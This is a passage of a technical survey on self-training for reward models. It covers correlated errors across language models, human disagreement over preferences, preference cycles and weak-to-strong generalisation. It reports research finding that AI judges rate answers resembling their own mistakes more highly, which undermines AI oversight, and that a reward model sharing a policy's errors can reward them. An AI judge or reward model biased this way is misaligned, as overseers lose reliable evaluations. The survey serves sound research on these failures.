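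Training each model on the other's labels tends to make them agree. Wang and Zhou prove that both models eventually converge, as does the amount of disagreement between them. If that disagreement ends up near zero, the models' labels can no longer correct each other's errors, and co-training becomes ordinary self-training. They suggest that training past this point causes overfitting, which would explain why accuracy stopped rising and then fell in earlier language-processing experiments.

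Disagreement can shrink because the models have corrected each other's mistakes or because they have copied them. If the models disagree on 5% of pairs, each might be wrong on 2.6% of all pairs, assuming independent errors. But each could also be wrong on 30%, with both wrong on 27.5%. Copying is a greater risk when both models read the same text, because each can then learn whatever cue produced the other's errors.

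### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set of results, from 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

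These percentages do not carry over to preference pairs, because two judges that are both wrong about a two-way choice always agree. For reward models, we need to know how often errors fall on the same examples. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives an early indication, having found that all 37 models it tested failed on the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. With independent errors, there would probably be no question that all 37 got wrong, even if each model got 70% of the questions wrong. Some of the 160 may have had a wrong answer key, and others may just have been very hard, but hard examples also weaken co-training.

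Shared mistakes also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This may be partly because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. But the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so models still shared errors in late 2026.

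Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to reward modelling, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. They compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the overlap, because any mistake in the human rating appears in both models' errors. If human ratings were as noisy as the models' own, two models with unrelated errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

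Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure overlap in a way that does suit two-way choices. For these, their measure reduces to

(observed − expected)/(1 − expected),

where "observed" is the share of examples on which two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. The independent judges in the table score 0, and the overlapping judges score (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.52. Calculating the expected share requires each judge's accuracy, and therefore human labels.

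Goel and colleagues applied the full measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If reward models behave the same way, the errors of different companies' models will become less independent as the models improve.

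The same work tested whether a student learns more from a labeller unlike itself. Across 12 pairs of a small labelling model and a larger student, on 15 language tasks, students more similar to their labeller improved less after training (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between labeller and student, and controlling for them weakened it to −0.35. This fits the co-training argument but does not establish that dissimilarity caused the gains.

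### Judges that favour answers like their own

Shared errors also affect how models judge each other's answers. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured their own outputs, and ask whether using a different model as the judge solves the problem. Nine judges, given no reference answers, decided whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges when accuracy was held constant.

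For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, with 51% compared with 41%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and the judge on 80%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures, the judge marks 55% + 9% = 64% of the model's answers correct. It accepts the 9% where both made the same mistake and rejects the 5% where only the model was right.

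A policy and a reward model built from the same base model are also likely to share mistakes. The reward model may then give high scores to the policy's errors, and pseudo-labels on the policy's responses would carry the same misjudgments into the next round of training.

### Candidate views for a reward model

Giving one model the prompt and the other the two responses is not a useful way to split a preference pair. Both responses answer the same prompt, so when their order is random, the prompt contains no information about which is better. A model that reads only the prompt therefore has an error of 50%, which makes the factor (1 − 2a) zero, and the student learns nothing from its labels.

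The responses alone reveal more, such as spelling mistakes or faulty arithmetic, but often not enough to tell which response is better. Zhou and Li's benchmark uses each pair of responses with two prompts, and the better response differs between them. A model that could not see the prompt would have to choose the same response both times, so it would be right for one prompt and wrong for the other.

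In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, the link text and the page came from different people. For a chatbot, the closest counterpart to the link text might be the user's next message, which can show whether the response solved the problem. That message would not be enough on its own, because many users say nothing useful, and users usually see only one of the two responses. Labels based on it would probably also share some errors with a model that reads the response, because flattery or a confident tone can mislead both the user and the model.

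**A scoring model and a model that writes critiques** are easier to obtain. The first gives each response a number, and the second writes out its reasons before choosing. Each reads the full prompt and both responses, so in principle each has enough information to judge. But they are two methods applied to one view, and they can learn the same surface cues. Their errors are most likely to differ on tasks where writing out the reasoning makes it possible to check a response. GRAM-R²'s gains fit this, since they were larger in mathematics and code than in chat. However, its separate explaining model could not serve as a second judge because it only wrote justifications for the label it was given.

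**Different base models** also receive the same text, and the measurements above suggest that their errors overlap considerably. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap depends on the kind of error. An older and a newer reward model might correct each other on length, where their biases ran in opposite directions, but probably not on admissions of doubt or agreement with a mistaken user, where all five models erred. Agreement between the models on pairs like these is weak evidence that they are right. If two base models are trained on the same seed labels, both can also learn the annotators' biases, which adds another shared source of error.

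**Different groups of annotators** could reduce that last problem. A developer might train one reward model on labels from each of two groups and compare the models. If the groups together make up the target population, and most people in each group prefer the same response, then most of the population prefers it too. Two models that perfectly predicted their own group's majority could therefore never both be wrong about the population's majority, whereas two models with independent errors sometimes would be.

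However, neither group's preferences are enough to predict the population's. Where the groups disagree, the majority preference depends on their sizes and how strongly each leans. Training each model on the other's labels would teach it the other group's preferences, which may be no closer to the majority's. Keeping only the agreed labels avoids this but leaves out the pairs on which the groups differ. If both groups come from the same narrow pool of paid annotators, their models can still agree on a preference that most of the wider population does not share.

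## Margin and human disagreement: how close comparisons limit self-training

Some guarantees for self-training require a *margin*, a gap that keeps the two classes apart, rather than correctly labelled neighbours or a second view. The word covers both a condition on where the pairs lie, which helps a model learn from its own labels, and a condition on how clearly people prefer one response, which helps it learn from theirs.

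### Two conditions with one name

A *data margin* is an empty region between the examples and the decision boundary. The *preference gap* of a pair of responses is the share of people who choose the more popular response, minus one half. It is 0.05 when people split 55 to 45, and 0.5 when everyone agrees.

Two standard conditions limit how many pairs can have a small preference gap. *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) sets them side by side for classification in general. For a preference gap g, they are:

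- **Massart's condition:** g is at least h for every pair, for some fixed h above zero.
- **Tsybakov's condition:** the share of pairs with g ≤ t is at most C × t^q for all small t, for some fixed C and q above zero.

With h = 0.1, Massart's condition rules out every pair with a majority smaller than 60%. Tsybakov's condition allows such pairs but requires them to be rarer the closer the split is to even. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) treats Massart's condition as the limit of Tsybakov's as the exponent q goes to infinity, and defines the geometric margin of a sample separately.

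A set of pairs can have either kind of margin without the other. In the triangle problem, changing the answer from 76° to 75° reverses the label, so pairs can lie very close to the boundary even though nearly everyone who checks the answer agrees. Now suppose every pair contrasts a 50-word answer with a 400-word one, and 60% of people prefer the short answer in each pair. The pairs form two well-separated groups, "first is shorter" and "second is shorter", but the preference gap is only 0.1.

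Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair's score difference determines its preference gap. If score differences follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point, then in 31% of pairs at most 60% of people prefer the more popular response. Massart's condition then fails for every h, but Tsybakov's holds with q = 1.

Larger preference gaps make human labels more informative. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition* bounds how far a classifier's error exceeds the lowest achievable error. The bound is a constant times n^(−(1+q)/(2+q+ρ)), where n is the number of labels, q is larger when close comparisons are rarer, and ρ measures the complexity of the possible rules. If ρ is close to zero, collecting 100 times as many labels divides the bound by 10 when q = 0, by about 22 when q = 1, and by 100 in the Massart limit, where q goes to infinity.

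*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar condition to the gap between the best response and each alternative. It bounds the *regret*, the average true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated score. If E is the average squared error of the estimated scores, the regret is at most a constant times a power of E. That power is E^(1/3) without the condition, E^(1/2) when q = 1, and close to E when q is very large. For E = 0.001, these are 0.1, about 0.03 and about 0.001. The bound applies to any estimated reward, including one from self-training, but it does not show that self-training reduces E.

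### When a gap in the data corrects the seed model

Oymak and Gulcu show what a data margin adds to self-training. In their model, each example is

x = y × X × μ + σ × noise,

where y is the true label (+1 or −1), μ is the one informative direction, X is a positive number that sets how far the example lies along it, and the noise follows a bell curve in every direction. The seed classifier is linear and points partly towards μ. It labels an unlimited pool, and a new linear classifier fits those pseudo-labels by least squares, without the seed labels.

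Without a margin, X can be arbitrarily close to zero and y × X follows a bell curve, so the whole pool forms a single bell-shaped cloud. Refitting then only rescales the seed classifier, as described earlier. Each pseudo-label depends only on the seed's score, and in a bell-shaped cloud, what remains of each feature after subtracting the part that score predicts is independent of the score. The features therefore contain no further information about the pseudo-labels, and least squares leaves their relative weights unchanged.

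If X never falls below some γ above zero, the cloud separates into two clumps, one for each true label. The seed labels most of each clump correctly, so knowing which clump an example belongs to now helps predict its pseudo-label. Least squares therefore gives more weight to μ. If the average of X² is 1 and σ ≤ γ ≤ 1, Oymak and Gulcu prove that

cot(angle between the new classifier and μ) ≥ (σγ/4) × (e^C − 6M), with C = α²γ²/(2σ²).

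Here α is the cosine of the angle between the seed and μ, and X is at most Mγ. A larger cotangent means a smaller angle. For example, if X is always 1, σ = 0.2 and α = 0.6, the angle shrinks from 53° to at most 13°.

The bound grows exponentially with the square of the margin, but it guarantees nothing unless e^C exceeds 6M, which requires a seed error below about 3%. In practice, seeds with much larger errors can improve. If X is always 1 and σ = 0.5, the exact least-squares solution shows a seed's error falling from 20% to 16.3% after one round, then to 11.7%, 6.8%, 3.4% and 2.4%, close to the best possible 2.3%. In this two-clump case, any seed that is better than chance improves if the pool is large enough, whereas in the single cloud it would keep its original error however many rounds were run.

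The margin in this model applies to X before the noise is added, so a few examples still fall near the boundary. Self-training can therefore work even if the region there is sparse rather than empty. But in the earlier bell-curve example, preference pairs are most concentrated at the boundary.

The widest gap in the data can also be one that doesn't separate the classes. Oymak and Gulcu give an example in which the classes are separated along one axis but a wider gap runs along another. Without labels, the wider gap looks like the better place for the boundary. A pool that pairs one model's long answers with another model's short ones could have this problem, because length would separate the pairs more sharply than accuracy does.

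For the single cloud, Oymak and Gulcu calculate how much regularisation helps. A weight penalty of strength λ multiplies the cotangent by

(1 + σ²)(σ² + λ) / (σ²(1 + σ² + λ)).

With σ = 1 and λ = 1, this is 4/3. Stopping after one training step instead gives a factor of 1 + 1/σ², which equals 2 here.

Using new examples in each round also helps. In a simulation with 400 features and 20 labels, three rounds of self-training, each on a new unlabelled batch, did noticeably better than 20 rounds on one batch, although they used three times as many unlabelled examples.

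### From a good seed to the best possible classifier

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, prove that self-training can approach the lowest possible error. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The two classes are equally common and have the same shape, with centres at μ and −μ. Each is symmetric in every direction and densest at its centre, with light tails and no extreme concentration of examples.
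- Training rescales the classifier to unit length after every step, so it cannot lower its loss just by becoming more confident.
- Every step uses a fresh batch of unlabelled examples.
- The seed's error is at most R²/(72 × C_ℓ × U′). C_ℓ depends on the loss function, and the density of each class in any two dimensions is at least 1/U′ within a distance R of its centre.

With d features, roughly d/ε² unlabelled examples are then enough to bring the error within ε of the best achievable, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof shows that as long as the seed meets the last condition, the average training step moves the classifier towards μ by at least a constant times the squared sine of the angle between them. The classifier therefore keeps moving towards μ until the two are nearly aligned.

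Preference pairs meet the first condition in one respect, because swapping the responses gives the two classes the same size and shape.

The limit on the seed's error is much harder to meet. For normal distributions, it is at most 0.16%, or 0.08% with the logistic loss that reward models use. Even the best possible classifier can meet it only if the two centres are nearly six standard deviations apart. Frei and colleagues call the seed a "weak" learner because its error does not have to shrink with ε, but it would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time. The seed models in the SSRM and SER experiments disagreed with at least 31% of their test labels. The limit is probably far stricter than necessary, but the theorem as it stands does not explain why those models improved.

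### Why a model's errors do not average out

Many theorems about noisy labels assume that the mistakes are random. For example, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves guarantees for training on randomly mislabelled pairs, including a case where mistakes are more common near the boundary. Such a theorem may not apply to pseudo-labels, because a seed model's 20% error may not be equivalent to a 20% rate of random flips.

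Suppose people prefer the more accurate response in each of 1,000 pairs. That response is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200. The table shows how many labels each rule contradicts when 20% of the labels are flipped at random, and when the labels come from a seed model that always picks the longer response.

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Contradicted by the accuracy rule | Contradicted by the length rule |
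|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with random flips | 200 | 200 | 320 |
| Seed model that prefers length | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Random flips leave about 160 of the 200 unusual pairs correctly labelled, so the accuracy rule fits best. The seed model mislabels all 200, so the length rule fits its labels perfectly. With 100 times as many pairs, these proportions stay the same, so the extra data makes the right rule easier to identify when the errors are random but strengthens the evidence for the wrong rule when they come from the seed model.

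A model's errors are a fixed function of the pair, so judging the pair again produces the same errors. Sampling several verdicts can average out some random fluctuation, but not a consistent bias. Co-training avoids this problem only if the student uses a second view of the data in which the first model's errors look random. Frei and colleagues borrow techniques for *agnostic* noise, in which errors can depend on the example in any way, and this may be partly why they need such an accurate seed.

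### How often people disagree

The preference gap depends on people, so only human judgements can reveal it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the datasets MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four judgements each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

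The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, so its annotators appear to agree more than they did.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the ordinary crowdworkers and the screened experts who labelled MultiPref. The two experts assigned to each pair of responses gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a label. Among pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' labels ranked the six language models in the dataset in the same order. Averages can therefore hide disagreements that matter when a reward model trains on individual pairs.

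Three language models that Jha tested as judges agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Pseudo-labels from such a model would probably also favour the crowd's preferences over the experts'.

*SocialArena* (2026) asked three annotators to choose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, and all three differed on 8%. Two annotators chosen at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time. On a different task, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 81% agreement for human annotation of objective items and 76% for subjective ones. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because more label options leave more room for disagreement.

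People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of about eleven points.

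Removing a few careless annotators probably would not solve this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency in ratings of harmful content varied continuously between annotators, with no separate group of bad ones.

These agreement rates don't determine how the preference gaps are distributed. If a share p of people prefers one response, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68% could mean that people split 80 to 20 on every pair, or that they were unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Massart's condition holds with h = 0.3 in the first case, but even Tsybakov's weaker condition fails in the second.

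It takes many votes per pair to tell a close split from broad agreement. A panel of four, as in MultiPref, would be unanimous 13% of the time on a pair that splits the population 55 to 45. Jha notes that few preference datasets keep several individual judgements for each pair, so the distribution of agreement across pairs remains largely unmeasured.

Pairing models of very different quality may not avoid close comparisons. When Jha grouped MultiPref pairs by the overall quality difference between the two models, expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% to 51% of pairs in every group. Across 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. Its explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. A similar effect may occur in self-training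 when both responses in a pair come from one policy.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of reasons why annotators disagree. Three of the researchers then used it to label another 50 pairs from each dataset on which annotators had disagreed. They could assign several reasons to a pair, and the table shows the most common ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
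|---|---|---|
| Level of detail (verbosity) | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and a reasonable person could prefer either. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server, while the other displayed a command prompt and a question about what to do next.

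Most of these disagreements reflect taste or different readings of the request. Disagreements about errors are an exception, because annotators can miss a mistake or differ on how much it matters, and better-informed annotators might agree. On a matter of taste, collecting more votes estimates the split more precisely but does not make the split less even.

Verbosity, the main cause of human disagreement, is also one of the surface cues that mislead reward models. Some people prefer longer responses and others prefer shorter ones, so a rule that always favors one or the other will contradict many of them.

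A forced choice can also make a good response look bad. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants rated responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses, which were rated by three people. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia formed. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if every rating were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have at least two majority-accepted responses. The result still shows that a response that loses a comparison is often acceptable.

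### How a 55–45 split becomes a certainty

Suppose 1,000 seed pairs each contrast a brief answer with a detailed one, and people prefer the brief one 55% of the time. With one human label per pair, about 550 labels favour the brief answer and 450 favour the detailed one. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the brief answer scores 0.2 points higher, which corresponds to a 55% chance of being preferred.

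The seed model now labels 9,000 similar pairs. It scores the brief answer higher in every pair, so all the new hard labels favour brevity. Combined with the original labels, brevity wins 9,550 of 10,000 comparisons. Retraining on all 10,000 raises the brief answer's lead to 3.1 points, or a 95.5% chance of winning. The model still ranks every pair as the majority does, so it has not drifted, but it now gives almost no weight to a large minority's preference.

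The exaggeration can cause errors on other pairs. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for accuracy and 0.2 each for brevity and plain formatting. An accurate response then scores 1.6 points higher than an inaccurate one that is both shorter and plainer. If the model goes through the same self-training separately on pairs that differ only in accuracy, only in length or only in format, accuracy rises to 4.4 points and brevity and plain formatting rise to 3.1 each. The inaccurate response now scores about 1.7 points higher. Including pairs that combine the three features would correct this, since the seed model labels them correctly. Without them, the model misjudges new pairs even though all the labels it retrained on match the majority preference.

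A small preference gap also makes the seed model more likely to pick the minority's response. With 25 labels on pairs that split 55 to 45, most of the labels favour the minority's response 31% of the time. With an 80 to 20 split, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. Training on hard pseudo-labels can then make the model nearly certain of a preference that came from sampling error.

Training on probabilities instead of hard labels avoids the exaggeration. If the pseudo-label for each pair is 55%, the best score difference stays at 0.2. A confidence filter would also help if the model gave close comparisons low confidence. For example, a threshold of 80% would remove every pair that the model correctly judged to be 55 to 45.

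Reward models do not reliably give smaller score differences to pairs of responses that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score difference could identify pairs with strong disagreement. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen other pair, so 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy on MultiPref | AUROC for divided pairs |
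|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on every annotator's label | 64.8% | 0.44 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.49 |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.40 |
| Model that predicts a mean and a spread | 66.4% | 0.62 |

The first four models did slightly worse than chance, so a filter based on their score differences would keep many divided pairs. Training on every individual label did not help, even though those labels contain the disagreement.

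The last model, which Zhang and colleagues developed, predicts each response's average score and how much people's scores vary around it. It was better at identifying pairs that people disagreed on, without losing accuracy, so a developer could use the predicted spread to leave such pairs out of self-training. With an AUROC of 0.62, however, it still makes many mistakes, and none of these experiments tested it in a self-training loop.

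Ambiguity also makes a model's error harder to measure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, in studies of text labelling rather than preferences, models' agreement with a held-out person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a model cannot agree with everyone when people disagree. But if models also make more real mistakes on ambiguous texts, the conversion from observed to true error described earlier will underestimate those mistakes.

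### When the majority preference goes in a circle

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses the Condorcet paradox to show that a group can have majority preferences that no reward model can represent, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

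Any ranking of the three responses gets at least one of the three majority preferences wrong. If the model scores each response separately, its pseudo-labels always follow a ranking, so self-training keeps adding labels that contradict the preference it got wrong. More flexible models can represent cyclic preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained one that describes each response with several numbers. That model almost perfectly predicted preferences that were deliberately made cyclic, while a Bradley–Terry model did much worse. Because the cycles were deliberate, this result doesn't show that real preferences are often cyclic.

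Most evidence on how common cycles are comes from neighbouring subjects. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) found no cycles in majority preferences in a selected subset of people's sushi rankings. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) studied judgements about which document better answers a search query. Combined judgements were consistent in 96% of triples when people had to choose a winner, but in only 75% when they could also declare a tie. Many of the inconsistencies therefore seem to involve close comparisons.

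For chatbots, *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at triples in which one language model beat a second and the second beat a third in most of their comparisons. A Bradley–Terry ranking preserved that order in 77% of triples from Chatbot Arena and 57% from a smaller dataset. Some of the failures may be noise rather than true cycles, because a narrow majority over a few votes can favor the model that people generally like less. If people are evenly split on all three pairs and each pair gets one vote, a quarter of triples will look cyclic by chance.

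AI judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found them in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable judgements on long answers and in 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. If such a judge writes the pseudo-labels, some of the cycles in the training data will come from the judge rather than people. Skywork-Reward-V2 corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they form cycles and conflict with a trusted reward model. This removes noise, but it would also remove a real cycle in the majority preference.

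Preference cycles are probably a smaller problem for self-training than close comparisons. The available evidence suggests that clear preferences rarely form cycles, while pairs on which people disagree are common.

### Separate preferences for separate users

Predicting each person's choices separately is one way to avoid erasing a minority's preference. Xu and colleagues do this in PerSPL, described earlier, which fits a separate confidence curve for each user. The same unlabelled response can then receive a positive pseudo-label for one user and a negative one for another, so the method can in principle preserve both preferences when a population splits 55 to 45.

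Whether unlabelled responses help depends on the penalty that pulls each pair's average score towards zero and so makes scores comparable between prompts. Xu and colleagues tested the penalty in two settings on HelpSteer2 and two on Reddit summaries. For users in the original training set, adding unlabelled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. For new users, whom the model had to learn about from a few labelled examples, the gain was at most 0.6 points.

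Without any unlabelled responses, PerSPL scored 69.4% on Reddit summaries, only 1.3 points below its full result, so most of its 5.4-point lead over LoRe did not come from those responses. On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL reached 81.0% for new users with 12 labelled pairs each, compared with 78.4% for LoRe. That test had only 19 new users, and the averages varied by about two points between runs.

Only the Reddit and Chatbot Arena experiments used real individuals' choices. In the other two benchmarks, Xu and colleagues simulated users by weighting reward-model scores, or human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, differently for each user. These simulated users follow fixed formulas, so they always make the same choice when given the same comparison, except for deliberately added noise.

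Xu and colleagues also flipped labels at random for the simulated HelpSteer2 users. PerSPL's lead over MRM, the strongest competing method, grew to 5.1 points when 40% of labels were wrong and 6.7 points when 50% were wrong. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which response a user prefers, so the 6.7-point lead cannot come from learning users' preferences better. The experiment tests only random mistakes, which are easier to average out than a reward model's own mistakes.

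The unlabelled responses have to resemble the labelled ones to help much. In another simulation with 20% of labels flipped, unlabelled responses added 3.2 points when they came from the same six language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 points when they came from two other models.

A developer who wants the majority preference could have each user's model vote on a pair, but the users would need to represent the wider population. The 38 people in the Chatbot Arena experiment were unusually active users of one website. Giving each user a separate model also does not remove the uncertainty within one person's preferences. On Reddit summaries, PerSPL gives a response a hard positive label once its estimated probability of being on the user's preferred side exceeds 80%, so the next round of training treats a well-calibrated estimate of 81% as certain.

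## When a student model improves on the labels it was given

A large model (the *student*) trained on labels from a smaller model (the *teacher*) can become more accurate than the teacher. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. The student reads the same text as the teacher, so it has no second view of the data. But it may have better features from pretraining, which can make the true rule easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes.

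In self-training, the teacher and student are usually the same kind of model, which removes most of this advantage. Some of the gain may remain, and the model may also have learned to recognize quality during pretraining, so that a few seed labels are enough to elicit that ability.

### Why the true rule can be easier to learn than the teacher's errors

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies data with the mix of easy and hard patterns that Shin and colleagues describe, where only the student can learn the hard patterns.

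Suppose that of 1,000 pairs, 400 have only the easy pattern, 400 have both and 200 have only the hard one. The teacher correctly labels the 800 pairs with the easy pattern and guesses on the other 200, getting 100 wrong. The hard pattern appears in 600 pairs and matches the pseudo-label in 500 of them, so it still predicts the label well. A student that learns both patterns gets all 1,000 pairs right and contradicts the 100 wrong pseudo-labels. To fit those 100 as well, it would have to learn from irrelevant details of the pairs.

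Oh and colleagues prove that with plenty of data, the student gets close to zero test error early in training, while still contradicting a noticeable share of the pseudo-labels. In their experiments, training until the student fitted every pseudo-label raised its error back to about the teacher's level. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses error bounds to reach a similar conclusion, that too much optimisation on the teacher's labels can make the student worse.

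This mechanism works only when the errors in the labels are hard for the student to copy. It therefore doesn't correct a preference for longer responses, since a stronger student can measure length at least as easily as its teacher.

### How disagreement with the teacher measures the gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a simple bound for models that predict a number:

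student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The student's error and the teacher's error are also average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The functions the student can learn form a convex region, meaning that any average of two of them is also in the region. The region contains the true function but not the teacher. Training finds the point in the region closest to the teacher. The lines from that point to the teacher and to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, which gives the inequality.

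If the teacher and student are the same kind of model, the teacher lies inside the region, so the closest point is the teacher itself. The misfit and the guaranteed gain are then both zero, as in the bare loop. Simply making the student disagree with the teacher does not help, because a student that answers at random has a large misfit but isn't the closest point to the teacher.

Classifiers built from neural networks do not usually form a convex region. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove that condition and no longer require the student to be able to represent the truth. Their bound covers a family of losses and averages over repeated training runs. For squared error, it is

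student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2δ × √(student's error).

Here δ is the student's distance from the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. With the same teacher error and misfit as before, the student's error is at most 0.071 when δ = 0.02. When δ = 0.1, the limit rises to 0.133, which no longer guarantees an improvement.

The ideal student therefore matches the average of many possible teachers rather than the particular one that labelled its data. Averaging removes errors specific to one training run but keeps any mistake that all those teachers would make, so a bias shared by the seed annotators would probably remain.

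Xu, Yao and colleagues also find that confident students tend to gain more, and they recommend a loss called reverse cross-entropy for uncertain labels. On HH-RLHF, using it for the teacher's least confident labels raised a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 66.0% to 69.2%. But this loss is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the response the teacher scores higher, so it trains the student towards certainty even when the teacher's label is only 55%, as hard pseudo-labels do.

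### Smaller gains for reward models

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) started this line of research. Its experiments tested models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward model.

These figures measure the share of the gap recovered, with the teacher's accuracy as the baseline. They are not comparable with the 88% for SSRM, whose baseline was the same model trained on fewer labels.

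On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Adding a loss that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Students did much worse at reward modelling. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), which covers the same three kinds of task, reports that they rarely recovered more than 20% of the gap there, while the largest students often recovered more than 50% on language tasks. One possible reason is that preference labels depend partly on taste and on annotators' instructions, which a student cannot work out from pretraining alone.

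Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may make the problem look easier than it is. Pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well. It also contains far more about human behaviour than about the errors of small language models, so human mistakes might be easier for a future student to imitate than those errors are.

### Which gains survived on other preference datasets

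Le and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments came up earlier, tested whether a student's gains carry over to other preference data. For each of three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, they trained a teacher of one to two billion parameters on half of the labelled pairs. The teacher labelled the other half with probabilities, and a student of eight billion parameters learned from those labels. They did this three times each with Llama and Qwen models, and tested every student on its own dataset and on the other two in its category.

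With plain training, the student beat its teacher on its own dataset in 9 of 12 cases. Those nine students also beat their teachers in 17 of 18 tests on other datasets and tied in the other. The table averages over all 12 students and includes results for ANCHOR, a method Le and colleagues propose that penalises changes to the student's pretrained internal representations.

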